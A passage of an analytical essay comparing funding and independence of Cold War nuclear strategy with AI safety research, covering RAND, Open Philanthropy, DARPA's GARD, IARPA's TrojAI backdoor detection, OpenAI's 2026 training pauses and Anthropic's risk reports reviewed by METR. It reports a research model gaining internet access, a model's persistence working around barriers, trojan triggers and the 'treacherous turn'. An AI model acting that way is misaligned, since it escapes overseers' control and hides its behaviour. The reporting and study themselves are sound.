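Rapoport used game theory himself, so the strategists could not accuse him of failing to understand it. A reviewer in the *New York Review of Books* thought nobody could have introduced the subject more gently or persuasively. Rapoport wrote *Strategy and Conscience* partly as a moral protest, but he believed the strategists would ignore moral protest alone. He therefore also attacked their pride in being rational, as Peoples explains in *Strategic Studies and its Critics*, a textbook chapter named after Bull's article.

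One of his examples was the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who each choose sensibly end up worse off than they could have been. In the version below, each government decides whether to arm or disarm. The invented numbers in each cell show the outcome's value first to the United States and then to the Soviet Union.

| | Soviet Union disarms | Soviet Union arms |
|---|---|---|
| **United States disarms** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
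| **United States arms** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the Soviet Union disarms, the United States gets 5 by arming and 3 by disarming. If the Soviet Union arms, the United States gets 1 by arming and 0 by disarming. Arming is better in both cases, and the same holds for the Soviet Union, so both arm and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both disarmed.

If the American government instead fears an accidental war so much that it values mutual disarmament at 6, arming is no longer its best reply to an opponent who disarms. The advice changes because someone has judged the country's values differently, while the mathematics stays the same. Game theory cannot determine which number is right. Rapoport also argued that American and Soviet ideologies differed so much that an analyst could not treat the two governments as players with equivalent interests. In *Deadly Logic*, Green wrote more bluntly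 that game theory could at most supply "an algebraical illustration of a verbal argument that one has already made".

Both critics thought that the strategists had disguised a moral choice as a technical one. Green thought the real error in this kind of theory was trying to separate the analysis of a policy from its politics and morality. Rapoport compared the strategist to a chess player, who could not keep playing after coming to see the pieces as living souls.

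The strategists' defenders had two good answers. They said that Rapoport exaggerated the influence of game theory, and RAND's history supports them, since Charles Hitch had already called the theory disappointing for RAND's purposes. Bull also pointed out that a proposal to disarm is strategic reasoning too, because it depends on a claim about how weapons affect the chance of war. Like Kahn, the disarmers had to reason about nuclear war without having experienced one.

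Green partly accepted this, but he also criticized a writer on his own side of the argument. J. David Singer, a political scientist who favored disarmament, used the strategists' vocabulary and methods to expose contradictions in deterrence theory. But Green thought that when Singer used them to argue for disarmament, he made a better case against it. If the method failed a disarmer as badly as it failed Kahn, Kahn's sponsors could not be the only ones at fault.

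The critics largely won the argument about abstraction. Bull agreed that strategic studies had become too abstract and technical, and he regretted the lack of attention to history and actual cases. Peoples adds that Bernard Brodie, who had encouraged strategists to borrow from economics in the late 1940s, came to regret the result. By the 1980s strategists such as Robert Jervis and Colin Gray were criticizing their predecessors' idea of rationality, though Gray had little patience with critics from the left.

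### Charges that need only secrecy

Green thought that any competent intellectual could follow the main arguments about nuclear strategy, except for the classified material. That was a large exception. When the magazine of the Air Force Association, a private group that supports the service, reprinted Wohlstetter's essay in 1959, it warned in an introduction that Soviet delivery systems were growing in number and sophistication faster than American ones, a claim readers had no way to check.

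The argument could depend on how many missiles the Soviet Union had. If an attacker needs two missiles for each of 100 bases, it needs 200. The Soviet Union had only four long-range missiles in 1961, far too few for such an attack. Its bombers and shorter-range missiles could still threaten some bases, especially those overseas. Green used the missile gap as his example of official information that was "not only inadequate but tendentious".

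Because of secrecy, outsiders could not test claims and had to trust or reject them without checking. Insiders such as Ellsberg saw the secret estimates, which were wrong, and believed them. Neither problem depended on military funding. A professor with a security clearance and a university salary would have read the same estimates.

The insiders could fairly reply that the discovery that ended the missile gap also came from secret intelligence, so people without access could not have made it. Much of what Green found wrong with Kahn was also in print. Publishing the Soviet missile count would have improved the debate about surprise attack, but it would not have shown how an economy behaves after losing its largest cities.

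### Charges that need a sponsor

Other critics focused on who paid for the research. *The Rand Corporation and Our Policy Makers*, a 1960s *Atlantic* article, estimated that the federal government financed about 65 percent of American research and development and that 92 percent of this money went to defense. It said scholars had enlisted in a "paramilitary" branch, neither fully military nor fully civilian. J. William Fulbright, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, complained that social scientists who should have been independent critics of government policy had become its agents. Chomsky endorsed Fulbright's charge in *The Menace of Liberal Scholarship*.

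Critics who argue this way usually complain that the strategists served the interests of one armed service, exaggerated threats, and took the client's goals for granted. The first complaint clearly applies only to strategists who have a client.

The criticism that strategists exaggerated threats depends on their sponsor only when the critic adds a motive. Blackett could say that Wohlstetter overrated the danger of a surprise attack without mentioning his employer. The claim that Wohlstetter did so because the Air Force wanted more money is separate, and it fits poorly with his basing study, which many officers disliked. The missile gap fits that claim better, since the Air Force stood to gain from its own high estimates of Soviet missiles.

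It is less clear whether the complaint about goals depended on the sponsor. In Green's view, Kahn gave disarmament and surrender no serious attention, even though surrender is "surely one simple way of surviving". A sponsor that exists to fight wars has little reason to pay for a study of surrender. But an analyst without a sponsor can also take goals as given, because that is how the method works. In an exchange about game theory with the reviewer D. W. Harding (Davis and Harding), the mathematician Morton Davis writes that it is "all the same to the theory" whether a player is hostile or compassionate. A strategist who uses the theory has to get the goals from outside it, though not necessarily from a client.

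National loyalty is another reason strategists might not question their client's goals. Bull appealed to it in their defense, saying that they were no more and no less sensitive to moral questions than other educated people in the West, and that their apparent indifference was usually a stronger belief in the moral worth of American and Western aims. This is a good defense against the charge that they were for hire, but a poor one against the charge that they took goals for granted, because a person who sincerely shares the client's aims is even less likely to question them than one who serves them for money.

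Green put less weight on money than his harsher sentences suggest. He warned that experts might put their reputations "at the service of whoever can command their loyalty". But he thought a large part of the explanation was that some people wanted influence, even if they had to overstate what they knew, and a strategist could have that motive without a contract.

Some critics even thought the strategists were too far from the military. The British scientist Solly Zuckerman later charged that RAND's work on strategic forces was done in isolation from officers and policymakers. Wohlstetter angrily rejected this in a letter to The New York Review of Books. In defending the work against the charge that it was unrealistic, he also confirmed that RAND was in close contact with its military client.

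### What a paymaster can and cannot prove

Bull wanted to judge the strategists' critics by the substance of what they said, and the strategists' own arguments should be judged the same way, regardless of who paid for them. If Wohlstetter's figures for the cost and survival of bombers were right, his conclusion about bases followed, whether the Air Force or a peace group funded his work.

Bull's own career supports the rule. According to *Remembering Hedley* (Bell and Thatcher, 2008), he began working in 1956 for Philip Noel-Baker, a former British minister who was writing a book in favor of general disarmament. Bull's first task was to search the records of the 1930s disarmament conferences for signs that the powers had come close to a deal. He found that their differences had remained wide and grew as tensions rose. They stopped working together in 1957, and in 1959 Bull published a long,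 critical review of Noel-Baker's book. The British government later appointed him to head an arms control research unit at the Foreign Office. Someone who knew only his employers would have guessed his views wrongly in 1957 and might have dismissed his 1968 defense of the strategists as the work of a government man.

The rule covers one argument at a time, however, and a client can distort a body of research without distorting any single study. Suppose honest research on twenty questions about air power would favor the bomber on ten and not on the other ten. An air force pays for eight studies from the first group and two from the second. Even if every analyst is competent and truthful and every conclusion is correct, eight of the ten finished studies will favor the bomber, and a reader may conclude that the case for it is much stronger than it is.

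Who sponsored the research is therefore evidence about why the researchers left a question unasked, but it is strong evidence only under three conditions. The sponsor must have had real influence over which subjects were studied. The answer to the question must be one that could have hurt the sponsor. And people with other funding must have been asking the question at the time, since a question that everyone neglected may not have occurred to anyone.

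RAND's study of the Navy's Polaris submarine partly meets all three conditions. The Air Force paid for most of RAND's work and stood to lose if the study favored Polaris, and the Navy had good reason to raise the subject. One could have predicted from the Air Force's interests that it would try to stop the study, but not that RAND would finish it.

Disarmament is a less clear case of a sponsor's influence than the critics supposed, because a defense institute produced a paper on it. Its absence from Kahn's work looks suspicious, since Blackett, Rapoport and Noel-Baker all wrote about it without an air force to support them. But Green's own notes list Schelling's 1961 paper *The Stability of Total Disarmament*, which came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, one of the research groups that Hounshell says served American military planners. Green complained that Schelling's later writings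 treated general disarmament with disdain, but that is an objection to Schelling's judgment and has to be argued on the merits.

Critics still make the sponsor charge. A contributor to Military Strategy Magazine (2025) calls for a "dissenting war studies" that resists capture by insiders. Insiders can capture a scholar with access, invitations and the hope of influence as well as with money, so the complaint resembles Green's point about ambition.

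If AI safety researchers had no military client, they could fairly say that no armed service had chosen their questions or gained from their estimates of danger. They would still need to answer anyone who asked, as Green asked of Kahn, where a probability came from or whether outsiders could see the data behind it. And if they took their goals from a company, a government or one another, the lack of a military client would not show that anyone had examined those goals.

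## Who paid for AI safety research before 2023

In 2014, two small institutes did almost all the research called AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford together spent $1.75 million that year, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). The field's spending rose to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. By then, more than 50 organizations had some kind of AI safety program.

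MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and spent its early years publicizing the problem. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to mathematical research on how a very capable machine could reason reliably. It was funded by donations. In 2016, soon after an individual supporter, Blake Borgeson, gave $300,000, a foundation gave $500,000, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant so far.

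The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), 60 percent of its funding up to 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, through which the benefactor James Martin supported it, 20 percent from the reinsurance company Amlin, and 20 percent from private donors. Governments also contributed, though not through their armed forces. The European Union paid for an early project on the ethics of human enhancement, and the European Research Council later gave €2 million for work on decisions under extreme uncertainty.

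In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit in Boston, chose 37 research teams to share about $7 million. The money came from the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). One award of $136,000 funded a study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control", as Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports.

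Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, soon became the field's main funder. The grant-making foundation gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In August 2016 it paid for the launch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell, hoping an academic center would help establish AI safety as a field. The table lists Open Philanthropy's grants to the institutes in this section. The FHI figures are Sandberg's. The others come from the records of Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation, Good Ventures, such as *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

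| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | FLI | $1.19 million |
| 2016 | MIRI | $0.5 million |
| August 2016 | CHAI | $5.56 million over five years |
| 2017 | FHI | £1.6 million |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |
| 2018 | FHI | £13.3 million |
| January 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $55 million over five years |
| February 2019 | MIRI | $2.65 million over two years |
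| 2020 | MIRI | $7.7 million |
| January 2021 | CHAI | $11.96 million over five years |
| 2021 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $46.92 million in two grants |

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that writes for national-security officials, received nearly twice as much as all the other recipients in the table combined.

### How a donor differs from a client

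Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI shows how a donor judges research. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed five recent results that MIRI submitted, and a program officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's plans. Most reviewers found the work difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also thought the work especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

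The foundation gave MIRI $500,000 anyway, instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered. It reasoned that few people were qualified to judge the work, that the reviewers might be wrong, and that a neglected field needed more people and more variety. A year later, an outstanding machine-learning researcher wrote a very positive review of one MIRI result. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives this review as the main reason for a larger grant. The foundation now meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget, although it remained skeptical of the research overall.

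The Air Force could check Paxson's bomber plan against the number of bombs the country had. Open Philanthropy had no comparable figure for judging MIRI's theorems and had to rely on the opinions of other experts. Those opinions were hard to use because MIRI had predicted that reviewers with little time would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress.

A donor chooses which fields and people to fund but, unlike an operational client, does not have to act on the research. If MIRI's theory was mistaken, Open Philanthropy would lose money, but none of its own plans would fail. It could therefore support an unpopular idea for years, which can be valuable when the experts are mistaken. But a bad idea could also keep receiving money for as long as the donor found it promising.

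Donors still have power over what researchers study. Open Philanthropy told MIRI that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support beyond two or three years without a stronger case for the work. It also favored MIRI partly because they had similar values. If one foundation provides much of a field's money and prefers people who share its outlook, the field may produce too little work by people who doubt it, even if every grantee is free to reach any conclusion. Open Philanthropy did try to encourage disagreement, and it valued MIRI partly for its unusual approach. But MIRI differed from other safety researchers mainly by being more pessimistic, so funding it did little to test whether the danger was as great as Open Philanthropy feared.

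Funding can also end for reasons unrelated to the research. According to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, the FTX Future Fund gave roughly $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. It closed that November when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt.

FHI had one real client, the insurer Amlin, which paid it £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 to study the risk that insurers relied on the same imperfect catastrophe models, so one error could hurt them all at once. The work led to a scoring system for this kind of risk in 2015. Sandberg calls the work useful but "not a natural fit" for the institute, which later passed the subject on to another collaboration. He is much warmer about Open Philanthropy's unrestricted money, which let researchers follow their own judgment about what mattered most. Unlike Amlin, however, Open Philanthropy had no business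 reason to check their results.

### Project Maven

Many people who built AI wanted nothing to do with military work. In April 2017 the US Defense Department launched Project Maven, which used AI to interpret drone video and could have helped aim drone strikes. The news site Gizmodo revealed in March 2018 that Google was taking part. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* that by early April more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a protest letter. The signers wrote that Google should not be in "the business of war". According to The Washington Times (2018), they asked for a policy that neither the company nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". Fortune (2018) reported that about a dozen employees resigned in May.

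In June Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published principles promising not to develop AI for weapons, a promise it withdrew in 2025. The promise was narrower than the signers' demand, since Google said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

The protest is good evidence of the mood among AI workers but weaker evidence about AI safety research. Few of the signers worked on safety, and the Pentagon was buying Google's technology, not commissioning studies of its dangers. The employees objected to sharing responsibility for killing, whereas RAND's critics worried about biased reasoning. Google had joined Maven before most of its staff knew about it, so whether they could keep their distance from military work depended on their employer. Some 600 employees made a similar appeal in April 2026, according to Quartz's *600 Google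 employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026).

### Defense and intelligence programs

Other researchers were taking defense money for closely related work. In February 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited proposals for a program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). GARD dealt with a weakness in machine learning systems. An attacker can cause a system to misread an image by making changes too small for a person to notice, or to misread a street sign by putting stickers on it.

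DARPA decided much more about the research than a donor would. Its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), set out a 48-month program in three phases. Every team had to defend systems that read still images, and also either audio or video. Teams had to work from published attacks and could not develop new ones for the project. DARPA did not let teams that built defenses run the evaluation, so that no team would evaluate its own defenses.

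The sums were large by the standards of AI safety. One GARD award gave University of Maryland researchers $3.1 million, according to UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*. That is nearly half of what AI Impacts estimated the whole AI safety field spent in 2016, though the award probably covered several years. DARPA (2021) described the weakness as a "safety challenge" when it released the program's testing tools to the public.

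IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced a program called TrojAI in the same month as GARD. It began in 2020 and dealt with hidden backdoors, or "trojans". A model with a trojan behaves normally in tests but changes its behavior when its input contains a trigger that an attacker has planted. For example, an attacker could tamper with the training data of a system that detects computer break-ins so that it ignores any traffic carrying a certain mark.

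*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways of finding such a backdoor. One is to search the numbers inside the model for statistical oddities, which is fast but works poorly on large models. The other is to work backward to an input that sets off the hidden behavior, which takes far more computing but was arguably more successful as models grew. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, ran the contest and scored research teams' detectors on models they had never seen.

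The program also looked for weaknesses in its best detectors. In one round on language models, the top four had perfectly distinguished clean models from tampered ones. When testers then tried them on models whose triggers worked less reliably, the worst of the four did about as well as guessing. The testers came from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Like RAND's Air Force division, the institute is a federally funded research and development center, a private non-profit research body tied to a government agency by a long-term agreement.

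IARPA published some unwelcome findings. Reese and colleagues write that nobody can yet be certain that a trojan has been completely removed, and that large language models have made the traditional detection methods obsolete. The Air Force, by contrast, had tried to stop RAND's Polaris report. But IARPA had less to lose, because the difficulty of removing trojans is a reason to do more research and doesn't threaten any weapon the agency wants to buy.

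TrojAI also studied a problem similar to a central worry of the donor-funded institutes. Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for an AI system that behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough. Reese and colleagues name this behavior as a subject for future research. A trojan differs because a person creates it, but in both cases the system passes its tests while its later behavior stays hidden.

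DARPA and IARPA were therefore much closer to being clients than Open Philanthropy was. They set the problems, supplied the tests and could use the results to protect government systems. But neither agency plans or fights wars. They develop techniques for other parts of the government, and a general or intelligence chief could ignore those techniques.

### Writing for security officials

CSET's founding director was Jason Matheny, a former head of IARPA who now runs RAND, and his team included veterans of the CIA and the Pentagon. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy argued that national-security officials often paid too much attention to technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and can feed an arms race. It hoped that better advice would make them more careful, but worried that good advice might not yet be possible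 and that CSET might prompt harmful regulation too early.

At RAND, the Air Force both paid for the research and used it. CSET was paid for by a private donor, so the officials who read its reports could act on them but could not cut its budget if they disliked one. That protected CSET from the kind of threat LeMay made over Polaris, but less so from the desire for influence that Green saw in the nuclear strategists. CSET still needed officials to listen, and one of its goals was to prepare its staff and students for policy jobs.

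The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) had an official client from the start. Congress created it through a 2018 defense bill, and members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose its members, according to The Washington Times (2021). Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, chaired the commission, and Matheny was a member. Government departments lent it civilian and military staff, as its executive director acknowledged in the *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Final Report*.

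The commission's 2021 report was mainly about winning a competition with China, but it also covered reliability. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) had a chapter on "justified confidence" in AI systems. The final version recommended that NIST provide standards and tools for measuring how far people could trust a model and its training data, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2021). An army has an interest in such tests because it cannot safely use a weapon that fails unpredictably. But wanting AI to be dependable enough to adopt gives an army little reason to ask whether it should adopt AI more slowly or not at all.

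### Where the claim held

Whether AI safety research had a state client before 2023 depends on how the field is defined. AI Impacts counted organizations that explicitly set out to reduce the risk to human survival from superintelligent machines. It left out mainstream computer science on verification and control, even where that work might prove useful. By this definition, the field largely lacked a state client. MIRI, FHI, CHAI and FLI's grantees worked mostly for donors and universities, and no armed service appears among their main funders.

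But the definition sorts researchers by their stated purpose, and people with different purposes can study the same thing. A field defined by its subject would include the search for hidden behavior in models, which intelligence money supported from 2020, and defenses against deliberate deception, which the Pentagon paid for from 2019. For that technical work, the claim was true only if "client" means an operational client like RAND's Air Force, because the work already had government sponsors that set problems and tested answers.

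## AI companies as employers and users of safety research, 2021–2026

In 2021 a group of former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic. Over the next few years, much of the work on making AI systems safe took place inside the companies that built frontier models, the most capable models of their time. These companies use their safety researchers' findings as part of the evidence when deciding whether to sell a finished model, whereas a donor to MIRI could wait years to learn whether a theorem mattered.

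### From a test to a release

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* set out the basic procedure in 2023. A company decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous, sets a threshold for each, and commits to particular safeguards at each threshold. It tests its models as they improve and is prepared to pause if the safeguards are missing.

OpenAI's version, the *Preparedness Framework*, has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it plans no release, presumably because such a model could do harm from inside the company's computers. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends the safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a board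 committee oversees the decision. Government institutes may also test a model before release, but the company decides whether to release it.

OpenAI's model Astra went through this process in the summer of 2026. On 7 August OpenAI judged that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and began using software to monitor all use of the model. It had previously required such monitoring only in training and tests. After further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had met the threshold, the first it had placed at this level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The finding required OpenAI to add stronger safeguards but did not rule out a release.

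This resembles RAND's relationship with the Air Force in that the researchers advise and somebody else decides. But RAND was a separate corporation, whereas the Safety Advisory Group consists of people who help run the company whose product they are judging.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for succeeding.) Its largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI cited an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra.

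Before the incident, OpenAI had monitored its riskiest runs but not every run in which a model could use tools. Afterwards it built a multi-stage system in which small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower and more expensive automated investigators. If those find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

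That rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. RAND's analysts never had such power over their client; Wohlstetter could tell generals that their bases were vulnerable, but he could not close any of them. The monitoring also requires substantial computing power. OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20 percent as much as generating the model output being monitored, so a job that occupies 1,000 chips would need roughly 200 more.

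The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered both training and evaluation of the most capable models. It followed the discovery that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior. Customers want a persistent model, but persistence can also lead it to work around deliberate barriers.

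On the day of the delay, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings previously unseen behavior.

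By November, some of this had become procedure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that frontier training now ran without live internet access and that the company's strongest models continually tested the containment. A central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model also had to pass one review before moving from research to use by staff, and another before release.

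All of this comes from OpenAI's own account of its conduct. The company says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gives no figures. OpenAI had motives besides caution. It announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure to answer for misuse of its models. A model that breaks out of its test environment also threatens the company's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work but neither was stopping.

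A company can still be a client if its motives are mixed, as the Air Force's were. The test is whether it uses the research when it makes decisions, and the evidence that companies do this is good. OpenAI held back training runs and a product after its researchers reported a problem.

Anthropic's position changed during the same weeks. In August it told Axios that its safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might call for such a pause. In late September the researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that both companies had reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety.

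### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic sets out its reasoning in long documents called risk reports. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's models might act on aims nobody intended and so contribute to a catastrophe, and judged the risk very low but not negligible. Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report, one by its own staff and one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both the redacted and unredacted drafts.

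The next report met more resistance. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's reviewers wrote in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that they did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version in ways that METR's updated review had anticipated.

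Anthropic published a fuller report on 14 August 2026, covering its models up to 15 July. The misalignment section of this *Risk Report* (2026) argues separately that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe hidden misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely. It adds that safeguards would probably still prevent much of the harm if some of these claims were wrong. The company raised its overall risk rating from very low to low.

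It also disclosed an embarrassing failure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not covered contractors' conversations for eleven months. Both the higher rating and the disclosure would be surprising if the company used its risk report purely as advertising.

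In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

A simplified calculation makes it clear why the reason matters. Let *m* be the probability that a model has harmful aims nobody has noticed, *a* the probability that such a model is able to cause a catastrophe if nothing stops it, and *f* the probability that the safeguards fail. The risk is then

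*m* × *a* × *f*

Suppose, with invented figures, that *m* is 10 percent, *a* is 1 percent and *f* is 50 percent. The risk is then 1 in 2,000. If a later model is far more able and *a* rises to 50 percent, the risk becomes 1 in 40, even though the model's alignment and safeguards are as good as before. A low rating that depends on a low *a* will therefore stop being valid as Anthropic makes its models more capable.

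Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments and changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic's conduct compares well with the Air Force's attempts to stop RAND's Polaris study. But the reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report and could not check the information underlying it.

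### What outsiders may see

That limit on access was already changing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team access like an employee's. Outside evaluators would examine evidence that Anthropic could not publish because it was commercially sensitive or would help malicious users, and then report their conclusions.

The first major results came out on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had much deeper access for this study than for its October review, which it wrote with little access and published without redactions. Outsiders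 also could not check Augenstein's 1954 missile report at RAND, but the Air Force was keeping secrets from the Soviet Union, whereas Anthropic is mostly keeping information from competitors.

METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know that something important is missing. Secrecy on this scale is not inevitable. METR studied AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and said that, apart from exceptions it noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

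Another difficulty is that Anthropic writes its own thresholds, judges whether its models have crossed them, and can change them afterwards. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report, though it may have had good reasons, as people learn more about what a threshold should measure.

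In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic at all. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted METR.

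The point about authority is hard to answer because METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot stop a release. The point about friendship is weaker. Before Gyges wrote, METR had said publicly that one of Anthropic's reports did not support its conclusion, and a month afterward it called part of another report far from adequate.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that even a fully independent auditor with complete access would lack an agreed standard to audit against. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Companies also seldom make structured, standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra's proposed remedy is to publish more of the evidence so that other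 researchers can help develop a standard.

### What happened to researchers who objected

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a Superalignment team under Jan Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured so far. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." *Fortune*, citing people familiar with the team, reported that it never received the promised share and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

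Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, the team's share of computing power would have shrunk, because the promise was based on what the company had in 2023 and the company was growing quickly. Leike's complaint also differed from RAND's quarrel over Polaris, because he described neglect. OpenAI could have neglected his team without disliking any of its results, since chips used by the team were unavailable for training products.

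Within days, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and that people who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreements also barred signers from mentioning that the terms existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he had not known about the threat to equity and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released former employees from the promise not to criticize it, except where the company had made the same promise to them.

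In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but that many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked the companies for anonymous ways to report concerns and a promise not to retaliate.

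California has since turned part of this into law with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with the act. It forbids developers of frontier models from silencing or punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the act, to the authorities or to a responsible person in the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The ban on retaliation covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety incidents, and it does not protect employees who go to a newspaper. It would not have helped Leike's team either, because giving a team too few chips is not retaliation.

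AI company staff speak in public more freely than RAND's analysts could, and some backed Anthropic in court in 2026. But they usually own shares in their employer, and Anthropic says that an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates. By that standard, Anthropic's safety researchers are not independent, even if they are honest.

### Access and feedback

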